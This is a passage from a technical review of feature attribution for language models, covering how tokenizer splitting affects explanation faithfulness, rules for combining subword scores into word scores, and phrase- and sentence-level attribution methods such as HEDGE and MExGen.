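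Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They rest on six points, one for each language in each of two model families. In the BERT family, the multilingual model split words only slightly more than its single-language counterparts did, and its explanations were more faithful than theirs. Much of the correlation therefore comes from a difference between the two families, which also differ in other ways. Zhao and Aletras left out Hindi because the multilingual and single-language models hardly differed in faithfulness there, and leaving out cases because of their outcome can make a correlation look stronger. Model size also affects the gap. With a larger version of XLM-R that has the same tokenizer, the average gap in sufficiency grew from −0.100 to −0.186, an increase that splitting can't explain.

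Zhao and Aletras ran a more direct test. They gave XLM-R and an English RoBERTa the tokenizer of French RoBERTa, kept most of their weights, and trained all the models on the same French tasks. These are the comprehensiveness results for two of the methods. The attention method uses the model's own attention weights as scores.

| Model | Tokenizer | Attention | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
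| French RoBERTa | French | 1.573 | 1.667 |
| English RoBERTa, adapted | French | 1.305 | 1.474 |
| XLM-R, adapted | French | 1.394 | 1.435 |
| XLM-R | Multilingual | 1.087 | 1.069 |

Switching XLM-R to the French tokenizer closed most of the gap in faithfulness between it and French RoBERTa. This is the best evidence that the tokenizer affects faithfulness, although the swap also replaced the token embeddings and covered only one language.

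The gap between multilingual and single-language models also depended on the test. It mostly vanished when Zhao and Aletras used softer versions of both tests, which disturb every token in proportion to its score instead of keeping or removing a fixed share of tokens. One possible reason is that a cut-off such as "the top 10% of tokens" can keep one piece of a word and drop the rest, which happens more often when the tokenizer splits more words.

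#### The evidence from ICE

Basu and Chakraborty reached a different conclusion with a framework called ICE, short for Intervention-Consistent Explanation. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on four English tasks and on sentiment analysis in six other languages. ICE keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, changes the rest, and measures how much of the original prediction remains:

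$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original answer, given the kept tokens, an empty input or the full text. In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty input gets 0.50. With only "gorgeous seductive" as input, the score is 0.72, so the retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 79%.

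Other tokens might score just as well, so ICE repeats the calculation with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of these sets that the explanation beats. A win rate of 50% is no better than chance, and Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate exceeds 60%.

ICE also changes the remaining tokens in two ways. Deletion removes them, which leaves short and unnatural text. Retrieval infill replaces them with tokens from other examples, which keeps the length but can bring in misleading words. In the film example, the win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with infill. The experiments found larger differences. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, attention scores for Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. In five of 28 such comparisons in English, the two methods put the win rate on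 opposite sides of a 55% threshold.

The results for GPT-2 show no simple relation between splitting and faithfulness. Token expansion here is the number of tokens per character compared with English, and the win rates are for attention scores:

| Language | Token expansion | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.8 | 15.8% | 23.9% |
| German | 2.0 | 49.1% | 52.2% |
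| Hindi | 8.1 | 65.4% | 68.8% |
| Chinese | 10.7 | 57.5% | 50.0% |

Gradient scores gave a similar contrast with deletion, 66% for Hindi and 14.8% for French. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so an expansion of 8.1 means about two tokens for every Hindi character. Although GPT-2's tokenizer splits Hindi into pieces smaller than a character, the model's explanations beat random ones more often for Hindi than for French.

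The French figure is fragile, however. GPT-2's win rate was 37.6% when Basu and Chakraborty used English reviews translated into French. A separate experiment in the same paper, on how many tokens to keep, gave GPT-2 a win rate of 49.0% on French, also with 20% of tokens kept.

Llama 3.1 offers a more reliable comparison. Its tokenizer splits French and German about equally, with expansions of 1.3 and 1.4, but the win rates with deletion were 80.8% for French and 39.1% for German. Infill gave similar rates of 81.8% and 35.1%. Because the splitting was so similar, something else must explain most of the difference. One possible explanation is the texts, since the French data came from film reviews and the German data from customer feedback.

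GPT-2's high score for Hindi also calls for caution, because a win rate measures which tokens move the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. With a standard prompt, GPT-2 classified English film reviews correctly only 52% of the time, about the same as chance, and it is unlikely to do better in Hindi. *The Token Tax*, by Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, found that higher fertility predicted lower accuracy for ten language models on exam questions in 16 African languages. An explanation in a heavily split language can still be faithful, since it can correctly identify what led a model to a wrong answer.

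#### What would reconcile the findings

Zhao and Aletras compared models on the same texts in the same language, so their results could reveal an effect of the tokenizer. Basu and Chakraborty compared languages using different texts, so larger differences between datasets could hide the tokenizer's effect within each language. The prompt alone can have a large effect. On English film reviews, the win rate of GPT-2's attention scores ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five wordings of the instruction.

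Both studies compare explanations with random ones, but they also use different measures. Zhao and Aletras report ratios, which depend on the margin between the two, while ICE reports win rates, which count only how often an explanation beats a random set. An explanation that beats 40 of 50 random sets has a win rate of 80%, whether the margins are small or large. Heavier splitting could shrink the margins, which would lower the ratios and leave the win rates unchanged.

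One could test these explanations by repeating the tokenizer swap in several languages, including Hindi, with ICE's random sets and both ways of changing tokens. If faithfulness rose each time a model received a tokenizer that split words less, tokenization would have its own effect, and the contrasts in ICE would mostly reflect the texts and models. If it rose only in French, Zhao and Aletras's result would be specific to that case. On the present evidence, high fertility is a reason to test an explanation before relying on it, but Llama's results for German show that explanations need testing even when fertility is low.

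## Moving from subwords to words: adding up scores or removing whole words

People who read an explanation usually want to know about words, so analysts who start with token scores have to convert them. They can add up the scores of a word's pieces, which gives a summed score, or take the mean or maximum instead. They can also treat each word as one unit from the start, so that the method only removes or adds it whole, which gives a grouped score. *TopEx* (2023) sums the pieces, *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum, and Walker and Ewetz average when they go from tokens to sentences. All three papers give the rule only in an appendix, but the choice of rule can change which word ranks first.

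### One review, three rankings

Suppose a classifier adds 1 point to a review's rating when "not" and "terrible" are both present, and nothing for either word alone. "Clever" adds 0.4 points whatever else the review contains, so the review "clever and not terrible" gets 1.4. If the units are whole words, the Shapley calculation credits the 1 point to whichever of "not" and "terrible" is added second. Each word is second in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, higher than the 0.4 for "clever".

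Now suppose the tokenizer cuts "terrible" into three pieces and the classifier needs all three to recognise the word. There are then four units, "not" and the three pieces, and whichever is added last gets the point. Each is last in a quarter of the orders, so each scores 0.25.

| How the word gets its score | not | terrible | clever | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
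| Sum of the pieces | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Mean or maximum of the pieces | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Summing ranks "terrible" first, with three times the score of "not". The mean and the maximum rank "clever" first. The classifier follows the same rule in every row, and the scores are exact, so more computing time would not bring the rankings closer together.

If the tokenizer splits "terrible" into $k$ pieces, the summed score of "terrible" is $k/(k+1)$ and that of "not" is $1/(k+1)$. With just two pieces, "not" already falls below "clever", although the tokenizer splits neither of those words. The distortion comes from uneven splitting. If both "terrible" and "not" had three pieces, each would have three of the six units, and the sums would again be 0.5 and 0.5.

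*Learning to Explain* uses the maximum subword score to make its evaluation "invariant to sub-tokenization differences". This stops a word from scoring higher merely because it has more pieces. But the maximum still depends on the tokenizer. In the review, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when the tokenizer splits "terrible".

Leave-one-out scores have a different problem, which is that their sum can be lower or higher than the score for removing the whole word. Suppose a model adds 1 point for a word if either of its two pieces is present. Removing one piece changes nothing, so each piece scores 0 and their sum is 0. Removing the whole word removes the point, so the word scores 1. In the review, the sum is too high instead. Removing any one of the three pieces of "terrible" loses the point, so the pieces sum to 3, while the whole word scores 1.

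Integrated Gradients has the same problem. If the bonus is the product of four variables, one for "not" and one for each of the three pieces of "terrible", every variable gets 0.25. If a single variable instead increases all three pieces together, it gets 0.75, the same as the sum of their separate scores. An analyst who wants "terrible" to count as one unit needs a method that removes the whole word at once.

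### When the two scores agree

An interaction is an effect that a set of units has only in combination. Its worth $d(T)$ is whatever the set $T$ adds beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets:

$$d(T) = f(T) - \sum_{S \subsetneq T} d(S)$$

In the review, "clever" alone is worth 0.4, the set of "not" and the three pieces is worth 1, and every other set is worth 0. The Shapley value divides each $d(T)$ equally among the units in $T$.

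When an analyst sums, a word $G$ receives a share of each interaction in proportion to how many of its units belong to $G$. When all words are whole, the interaction is divided equally among the words it touches. With $g(T)$ for the number of those words, the gap between the two scores is:

$$\text{summed}(G) - \text{grouped}(G) = \sum_{T \cap G \neq \emptyset} d(T)\left(\frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|} - \frac{1}{g(T)}\right)$$

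For "terrible" this gives 1 × (3/4 − 1/2) = 0.25, and for "not" it gives −0.25. If an interaction lies entirely inside $G$, both fractions equal 1 and the term is zero. The summed and grouped Shapley values therefore agree for every word when no interaction crosses a word boundary. They can also agree when interactions cross word boundaries, if each word in an interaction contributes the same number of pieces or if positive and negative terms cancel.

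For leave-one-out, the bracket becomes $|T \cap G| - 1$, so the error comes from interactions that involve two or more pieces of the same word, whether or not they also involve other words. This is why the word with two interchangeable pieces causes an error with leave-one-out but not with Shapley values, which give each piece 0.5 and the whole word 1.

#### The groupShapley theorem

Statisticians faced the same problem with tabular data, where several columns can describe one thing. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) computed Shapley values for whole groups of columns and compared them with the sums of the individual columns' Shapley values, which they called "post-grouped" values. They proved that the two are equal if the model is a sum of functions that each use only one group and the groups are statistically independent.

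Independence is needed because they replace a missing column's value with the value expected from the remaining columns, so correlated columns can interact even if the model only adds them up. The same can happen with text when an analyst fills a gap with a word predicted from the rest of the sentence. If the analyst uses a fixed filler instead, only the model can create interactions.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as Jullum and colleagues showed in simulations with ten columns in three or five groups. Adding products of two columns from different groups to a linear model did not make the two scores differ. This follows from the formula, because each group contributes one unit and both rules split the product in half. The scores did differ when the columns were correlated.

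Jullum and colleagues found a large gap between the scores in a non-linear model, even when the columns were independent. This is puzzling because each added term still combined just two columns from different groups, so the exact scores should have been equal. They estimated the expected values from 1,000 random draws, and sampling error may have produced some of the gap. The simulation is therefore poor evidence that more complicated pairwise effects make the scores differ.

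Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summed scores, which also take longer to compute. Grouping 50 columns into five groups cuts the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than 10 trillion. For a sentence of 20 words and 30 tokens, grouping the tokens into words cuts it by a factor of about a thousand. Grouped Shapley values also can't change when someone records the same information in different columns, while summed values can (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024, *Why Groups Matter*).

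Grouping has a drawback too. Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that it can hide an important part of a group. Similarly, one score for a whole number hides how the tokenizer split it.

### Keeping a word's pieces together

The Owen value, proposed by the game theorist Guillermo Owen in 1977, gives scores to the pieces without distorting the total for the word. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the calculation in two steps. First, each group, here a word, receives a Shapley value as if it were a single player. That value is then divided among the group's members. This amounts to averaging a piece's contribution only over orders in which the pieces of each word arrive consecutively.

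In the review, "not" and "terrible" first get 0.5 each. The three pieces of "terrible" then share its 0.5 equally, so each gets about 0.17. These add up to 0.5, the grouped score, so an analyst can show scores for both pieces and words in the same explanation without a contradiction.

SHAP, a popular library that implements Lundberg and Lee's approach, already does something like this. Its Partition SHAP method computes Owen values through a hierarchy that divides the text into parts, then into smaller parts, down to tokens. If a word is one of those parts, the scores of its pieces add up to the score that the method would give the whole word. The sum can differ if the hierarchy splits the word and groups part of it with a neighbouring word.

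*TopEx* sums Partition SHAP scores by word. These sums may be less distorted than sums of ordinary Shapley values, depending on whether the hierarchy puts each word's subwords in their own group. An analyst can check this by printing the hierarchy. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) doesn't need this check because it uses the text's own structure, with separate levels for paragraphs, sentences and words.

### What each rule assumes

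Lundberg and Lee's proof, which singles out the Shapley value for a given set of units, does not settle how to score a group of them. Kępczyński and Skibski (2026), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, compare three rules that all agree with the Shapley value when a group has one member:

- Sum: add the members' Shapley values.
- Merge: turn the group into one unit, leave everything else as it is, and compute that unit's Shapley value.
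- Union: take the first member's Shapley value, remove that member, recompute the next member's value without it, and continue until the group is gone. The total is the group's score, and it does not depend on the order of removal.

In the review, the word "terrible" scores 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 under these rules. The union score is so low because removing the first piece already destroys the point, so removing the other two has no further effect.

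Kępczyński and Skibski proved that each of the three rules is the only one that satisfies a shared list of basic requirements plus one further principle specific to that rule. The principles for sum and union apply when nothing is produced unless every unit is present. In that case, the sum principle requires a group's score to be proportional to its size, while the union principle requires all groups to score the same. The merge principle is that if a group always adds the same amount, whatever else is present, that amount is its score.

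They favour the union rule and illustrate it with four people. A and B together produce one unit of a good, C and D together produce another, and nobody produces anything alone. The sum and merge rules give both the pair A and B and the pair A and C a score of 1. The union rule gives A and B 0.5 and A and C 1, because losing A and B stops half of production, while losing A and C stops all of it. The union rule is therefore a sensible way to choose which two people to remove for the greatest damage.

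The union score is a poor measure for words that a tokenizer splits. If "clever" were split into two pieces and the classifier needed both, the word's union score would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, although its effect on the rating would be unchanged.

The merge principle fits words better, and summing subword scores can violate it even on ordinary text. Suppose a tokenizer splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending", and a film classifier adds 1 point for "happy" together with "ending", but nothing for "happy" together with "spending". In the text "happy spending", removing whole words never changes the rating, so both words have a grouped score of 0. But Shapley values average over the orders in which the subwords can be added, and in some orders "happy" and "ending" are both present before "sp", so the classifier adds the point until "sp" arrives. The Shapley values are then 1/6 for "happy", 1/6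 for "ending" and −1/3 for "sp". Summing gives −1/6 for "spending" and 1/6 for "happy", and both scores come from "happy ending", a phrase that the text does not contain.

Merging one word at a time can still mislead. If an analyst scores "terrible" as a whole word but scores "not" while "terrible" is split into subwords, "terrible" gets 0.5 and "not" gets 0.25. The words' scores are comparable and add up to the output only if all the words are whole in the same calculation, as they are in groupShapley.

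### Removing whole words in speech

These examples prove that the rules can disagree, but not how much the choice matters in trained models. The strongest measured difference comes from speech, where a few seconds of sound contain tens of thousands of input values, each a far smaller piece than a subword. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained a speech model nine times on each of several tasks, changing only the random seed. The nine versions were almost perfectly accurate and nearly always agreed, so a reliable attribution method should highlight the same parts of a recording in all nine. For each of the 36 pairs, Shen and colleagues measured how much the top-scoring 20% of units overlapped.

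One task was to identify what a spoken command asked for, which depends on particular words. When the researchers averaged fine-grained scores within each word, the overlap never exceeded 0.6 for any attribution method. It was much higher when they replaced whole words with silence instead. They had expected averaging to smooth out the noise, and suggest that it failed because each tiny piece of sound has a small and noisy effect.

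Whole words did not help in the same way when the task was to recognise the speaker or their gender. Clues to a voice are spread throughout the recording, so no single word has to matter much. A larger unit improved reliability only where it matched the kind of evidence the task required.

This experiment is limited evidence about subwords. It used the mean rather than the sum, and subword scores should be less noisy because subwords are much coarser than slices of sound. It also measured consistency rather than faithfulness, so a method could do well by picking out the same wrong word in all nine versions.

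### When the rules mostly agree

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) found much less difference between rules, but their units were larger than words. They gave six language models prompts containing worked examples, most of which fitted two different patterns. Turning "aa" into "aaaa", for instance, could mean adding two letters or doubling the number. One decisive example, such as turning "vvv" into "vvvvv", showed that adding was correct. They checked whether attribution methods ranked this example at or near the top.

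In the main experiments, Ye and colleagues summed the gradient scores of the tokens in each example. Taking the maximum instead gave the same overall pattern. They also tried averaging the vectors of an example's tokens and scoring the average as one unit, which made little difference except for one method on one task.

The examples within a prompt had much the same length, so none could gain a large advantage by having more tokens. The rules separated in an additional test, where a model wrote out its reasoning before answering and the reasoning could also receive credit. These are the shares of the total score that went to the reasoning:

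| Method | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 42.9% | 7.5% |
| Size of the gradient | 35.4% | 19.2% |
| Input × gradient | 23.0% | 23.1% |

Many small scores in a long passage can add up to a large sum, while the maximum counts only one token's score. With Integrated Gradients, an analyst who summed scores could report that the reasoning received almost half of the credit, while one who took the maximum could report less than a tenth. The agreement in the main experiments is therefore reassuring only for units of similar length, which excludes words split into different numbers of subwords.

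Ye and colleagues also tested a grouped score by erasing each worked example whole. This generally found the decisive example most often, though they note that the tasks favour erasure because only the decisive example settles the rule. It still failed in many cases. On one task, it ranked the decisive example first only 56% of the time for a small Gemma model. Without that example, the model was right 98% of the time when the correct rule was its default, and 0.5% of the time when it was the other rule. When the default was correct, erasing the example changed almost nothing, so the score was close to zero. Grouping fixes the error caused by two interchangeable pieces of one unit, but leave-one-out still misses a cue when something outside the unit can take its place.

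### From many numbers to one token score

Gradient methods give a score to each of the numbers that represent a token, so they have to combine these into one score per token before combining token scores into word scores. Adding or averaging lets positive and negative scores cancel, so 0.3 and −0.3 give 0. The L2 norm squares the scores, adds them and takes the square root, which gives about 0.42 for the same pair.

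In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) measured how much this matters. They used multilingual models that predict whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the word scores for English sentences with those for translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. They reasoned that a faithful method should give matching words similar scores. The table shows the average rank correlations. Saliency uses the absolute value of the gradient, and layer activation uses the activation values in one layer.

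| Method | Mean | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.059 | 0.720 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.188 | 0.610 |
| Saliency | 0.568 | 0.566 |
| Layer activation | 0.555 | 0.697 |

For input × gradient, switching from the mean to L2 raised agreement from almost none to the highest in the study. Agreement for saliency hardly changed, because absolute values can't cancel out. Zaman and Belinkov recommend L2 for most methods.

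The layer activation result is a reason for caution, because that method scored almost as high as the best one without measuring how the numbers affect the prediction. Translations can therefore receive similar scores for reasons unrelated to the model's decision, such as the size of the vectors for certain kinds of word. The difference between the rules also nearly disappeared on comprehensiveness, the test that removes the top-scoring words: input × gradient scored 0.295 with the mean and 0.315 with L2.

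L2 scores also have no sign, so they can't show whether "terrible" raised or lowered a rating, and unlike the original Integrated Gradients scores, they don't add up to the change in the output. For word scores to add up to that change, each token's score must be the sum of the values within it, and each word's score must be the sum of its tokens' scores.

### A finding that rests on summed scores

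In *Explaining News Bias Detection*, Ghosh (2025) chose to sum SHAP scores by word when comparing two models that label sentences from news articles as biased or unbiased. One model produced 63% fewer false positives than the other. That result comes from counting errors, so it doesn't depend on the attribution rule.

Two other findings do depend on the word scores. In the model that wrongly labelled more sentences as biased, words scored higher on average in those sentences than in the ones it rightly labelled as biased. Ghosh takes this as a sign that the model relies on strong but misleading cues. The study also lists the highest-scoring words, which include "bloated" and "dubious" for one model and "heartlessness" and "flippantly" for the other.

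Tokenizers tend to split rare, long words such as "heartlessness". If a model's output depends on how these words combine with their neighbours, summing subword scores could move them up the list and push down short words such as "not". Ghosh justifies the sum on the grounds that it preserves the additive property of Shapley values. It does, but scores from removing whole words also add up to the output, so this property doesn't favour either method. The hierarchy in SHAP may have kept each word's subwords together, in which case the sums need no correction. Ghosh did not test another rule, and scoring whole words in the same sentences would show whether the lists change.

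### Choosing a rule

Summing is harmless when every word in the text is a single token, when the method keeps each word's pieces together, as the Owen value does, or when a word's effect does not depend on other words. The last condition is plausible for a topic classifier that reacts to "football" wherever it appears, but much less plausible for negation, sarcasm or judging whether one sentence contradicts another.

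Split words can distort more scores than their number in English text suggests. The English RoBERTa tokenizer split 7.6% of words in Zhao and Aletras's data. At that rate, it would split one or two words in a 20-word sentence, but any word that interacts with a split word can also get a distorted score, as "not" does in the review. The risk is greater in comparisons across languages or models, because two tokenizers can split the same words differently.

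With a removal method, an analyst can usually score whole words directly and keep the token scores for questions about spelling, numbers or the tokenizer itself. With a gradient method, the analyst can check the results by removing each of the few highest-scoring words whole, along with any short words that could change their meaning, which takes only one extra run of the model per word. Leave-one-out and gradient scores can differ for reasons other than the choice of unit, so the fairest check also removes each word's pieces one at a time and compares the sum of their scores with the score for the whole word. If the two rankings differ, the pieces of some word are interacting, and any claim about which word matters most should state whether piece scores were added up or whole words were removed.

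## Choosing phrases, sentences or paragraphs in a long input

Words depend on their neighbours, so in a long input an analyst can score phrases, sentences or paragraphs instead of single words. A larger span keeps more of the meaning together, and removing it usually leaves text that still reads naturally. A text also contains fewer large spans than words, so scoring them takes fewer runs of the model. But larger spans give less detail, since the score of a 30-word sentence doesn't show which of its words mattered.

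### What word scores miss

In a Yelp review, the phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative although "favorite" is a positive word. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) found that four existing methods, including leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients, scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative. The paper proposed contextual decomposition, which scores a phrase of any length. The method was designed for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time.

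The method splits each of the network's activations $h$ into two parts:

$$h = \beta + \gamma$$

Here $\beta$ comes from the phrase alone and $\gamma$ from everything that involves other words. An LSTM often multiplies activations together, and expanding $(\beta_1 + \gamma_1)(\beta_2 + \gamma_2)$ gives four products. Only $\beta_1\beta_2$ goes into the new $\beta$, and the other three go into the new $\gamma$. The phrase's score is the part of the final output that comes from $\beta$. With this method, "my favorite" had a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one.

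Subtracting the scores of a phrase's parts from the score of the whole phrase then shows what the combination adds:

$$\text{interaction} = s(\text{not terrible}) - s(\text{not}) - s(\text{terrible})$$

In the invented film classifier that adds a 5-point bonus for "not terrible", "not" alone scores −1, "terrible" alone scores −3 and the whole phrase scores 1. Subtracting the two words' scores from the phrase's score gives an interaction of 1 − (−1) − (−3) = 5, which is the bonus. The leave-one-out scores are 4 for "not", 2 for "terrible" and 1 for the phrase, so the same subtraction gives 1 − 4 − 2 = −5. The sign is reversed because each word's leave-one-out score includes the bonus, so the bonus is subtracted twice.

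Murdoch and colleagues used this subtraction to test whether an LSTM had learned negation. They trained the model on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film reviews with human sentiment labels for every phrase, and the model classified 87.2% of reviews correctly. They searched for short phrases with a negation near the start, such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". The interaction scores from contextual decomposition clearly separated negations that made a phrase positive from those that made it negative. The leave-one-out scores for the two groups overlapped around zero.

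They also tested longer spans that covered one to two thirds of a review and had the opposite sentiment to the review as a whole. One review, for example, opens with "It's easy to love Robin Tunney" and then turns negative. They measured how well each method separated positive spans from negative ones, using a statistic that is 0 for no separation and 1 for complete separation. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, a gradient method 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and Integrated Gradients 0.33. Integrated Gradients gave a negative score to 87% of the positive spans.

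This early comparison changed the method and the unit together. Murdoch and colleagues added up word scores for the gradient method and Integrated Gradients, but scored each span as a whole with contextual decomposition. Leave-one-out can also remove a whole span, yet it did slightly worse than the summed gradients, so scoring whole spans did not by itself guarantee a better result.

### Building a tree of spans

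A 20-word sentence contains 210 continuous spans, too many to show. Hierarchical methods select some of them and arrange them in a tree, with single words at the bottom and the whole text at the top. Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, builds the tree from the bottom by clustering words into longer and longer phrases.

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, went in the other direction. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and considers every place to cut it in two. For two neighbouring spans $a$ and $b$, it calculates:

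$$f(S \cup \{a, b\}) - f(S \cup \{a\}) - f(S \cup \{b\}) + f(S)$$

It averages this interaction over different sets $S$ of nearby spans and cuts where the average is lowest. It then cuts at the next lowest point in any of the resulting spans, and repeats this until only words are left.

For the negative review "a waste of good performance", HEDGE kept "waste of good" together and ranked it as the most important span. When Chen and colleagues built the tree from the bottom instead, "waste" and "good" came together only at the last step. They suggest that a bottom-up method starts with more units, which makes the interaction estimates less accurate, and that early mistakes carry over into later merges.

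Another test compared HEDGE with ACD by scattering the words of each method's top span at random through the rest of the review. If the words matter as a phrase, this should lower the probability the model gives its original label. For an LSTM, that probability fell by 0.020 with HEDGE's spans and 0.015 with ACD's on short reviews, and by 0.050 and 0.038 on longer ones. HEDGE did better, but the effects were small. In a separate test, nine people saw each review together with its top-ranked span and used the span to guess the LSTM's prediction. They were right 89% of the time with HEDGE, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with ACD.

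#### Whether context should affect a phrase's score

In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue that a phrase should get the same score whatever surrounds it. To find out what "not" and "interesting" add in combination, an analyst has to subtract each word's own contribution from the score for "not interesting". If the score for "interesting" already reflects the "not" before it, the subtraction gives the wrong answer, as it did with the leave-one-out scores for "not terrible".

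Jin and colleagues showed mathematically that contextual decomposition and ACD do not meet this requirement. For example, when contextual decomposition passes $\beta$ through a non-linear function in the network, it averages the phrase's effect with $\gamma$ present and with $\gamma$ absent, so the words outside the phrase still influence its score.

Their alternative, sampling and occlusion, replaces up to ten words around the phrase with plausible words from a language model. It measures how much the output changes when the phrase is missing, and averages the result over 20 such replacements. The table shows how well several methods' phrase scores correlated with human sentiment ratings of the same phrases:

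| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Phrase given to the model alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |

HEDGE measures interactions in context, because Chen and colleagues argue that these interactions depend on the surrounding words, but it scores each span by giving the model only that span.

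Comparison with human ratings gives context-free scores an advantage, because the ratings describe a phrase's sentiment and not its effect on a particular prediction. A negative score for "favorite" in "used to be my favorite" may be correct if deleting the word removes a complaint. Context-free scores are suited to studying how a model generally treats a phrase, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that these scores reflect average behaviour. To explain why a model classified a particular review as negative, an analyst needs scores that take the rest of the review into account.

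### How fine an explanation a budget can support

With longer inputs, the number of model calls becomes a practical limit. A text of 300 tokens might contain 12 sentences. The sentences have $2^{12}$, or 4,096, subsets, so an analyst could run the model on all of them and calculate exact Shapley values. The tokens have $2^{300}$ subsets, a 91-digit number, which is too many to run.

Sampling avoids running every subset, but it still divides a limited number of calls among the units. A total of 300 calls allows 25 per sentence but only one per token.

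Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, studied this limit using information theory. Suppose that $k$ of the $d$ units matter and the analyst wants to find out which ones. Each call to the model provides at most $C$ bits of information, so $T$ calls can identify the right units reliably only if:

$$\log_2 \binom{d}{k} \le T\,C$$

When an explanation needs more bits per call than $C$, the probability of error provably approaches 1 as the number of calls grows. This holds for any algorithm, including one that chooses each call based on earlier answers.

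Identifying three important sentences out of 12 means choosing among 220 combinations, which takes 7.8 bits of information. Identifying three important tokens out of 300 means choosing among about 4.5 million, which takes 22.1 bits. If each call to the model provided 0.1 bits, the sentences would need at least 78 calls and the tokens at least 221, which is less than three times as many calls for 25 times as many units. But if the analyst wants an accurate score for every unit, the required information grows in proportion to the number of units, so the tokens need about 25 times as many calls.

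The experiments in *The Query Channel* do not use language models. In a simulation with 12 units, two of which mattered, an exhaustive search succeeded with a number of calls close to the predicted limit. Standard regressions, similar to those in common explanation tools, needed more calls. Karakaya and Ercetin then cut a photograph of an astronaut into more and more patches and tried to explain an artificial model that summed the brightness of the face and added some noise. With 300 calls, the explanation was accurate for few patches, deteriorated from about 150 and became useless near 300.

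That collapse is weak evidence for the theorem, because a regression with 300 unknowns and 300 noisy measurements would be unreliable anyway. For text, Karakaya and Ercetin only argue that splitting it into too many tokens could have the same effect. Their results are a good reason to allow several calls per unit, but don't give a reliable threshold for tokens or sentences.

Their theory also treats interactions between units as noise. In a simulation with strong interactions, the error rate stayed above zero even though they added no random noise. This suggests another advantage of well-chosen spans. If "not" and "terrible" are separate units, their interaction adds noise to both scores, whereas a single score for "not terrible" includes that interaction.

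### Scoring sentences first and phrases later

MExGen, the framework that Monteiro Paes and colleagues developed, saves calls by looking closely only at the parts of a text that seem to matter. It works in five steps:

1. Divide the text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. To find phrases, the software uses a parse tree, a diagram of which words in a sentence depend on which. A branch of up to ten words becomes a phrase, and the software divides longer branches again. It then joins up some fragments, such as "to" and "the store".
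2. Choose a way to turn the model's answer into a number. This is the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens or, if the model returns only text, the new answer's similarity to the original.
3. Score the large units, usually sentences.
4. Select the highest-scoring sentences and divide them into phrases or words. For a small summarisation model, Monteiro Paes and colleagues selected up to three sentences. For larger models, they selected the top quarter.
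5. Score the new phrases together with the sentences that are still whole.

Their illustration of the second step shows that a similarity score can drop when the wording of an answer changes, even if the answer is still correct. A model answers a question about Beyoncé's birthplace with "She was born and raised in Houston". When "and raised" is missing from the source text, the model answers "She was born in Houston", and the similarity drops from 1 to 0.4.

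MExGen can score the units with leave-one-out or with C-LIME, a variant of the popular method LIME. LIME removes random sets of units, records the outputs and fits a formula that adds up one score per unit. It normally needs thousands of model calls, whereas C-LIME uses five or ten per unit and removes at most three units at a time.

Suppose MExGen splits three of the 12 sentences into four phrases each. The second round then scores nine sentences and 12 phrases. At ten calls per unit, the two rounds take 120 + 210 = 330 calls, compared with 3,000 for scoring all 300 tokens.

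#### How well it works

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on news summaries and on questions about a short passage. They removed the units with the highest score per token until 20% of the text was gone, and measured how far the output moved from the original. C-LIME outperformed Partition SHAP in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The widest gap was for Llama 3 on the questions, with 56.4 for C-LIME and 38.5 for Partition SHAP. The exception was Flan-UL2 on one set of news articles, with 33.2 for Partition SHAP and 32.1 for C-LIME. Leave-one-out, the simplest choice, was usually slightly below C-LIME.

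MExGen also did better than asking a model to rank the parts of the article that mattered most for its summary. For DeepSeek-V3, MExGen scored 12.7 against 10.5 on one set of articles and 14.1 against 13.5 on the other.

These tests support the whole procedure, but they don't show that its spans are better, because Partition SHAP differs in both its spans and its algorithm. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave standard LIME the same spans as C-LIME, C-LIME still clearly outperformed it, so the difference in that comparison came from the algorithm. In their user study, 56% of participants preferred the mixture of sentences and phrases and 44% preferred sentences alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

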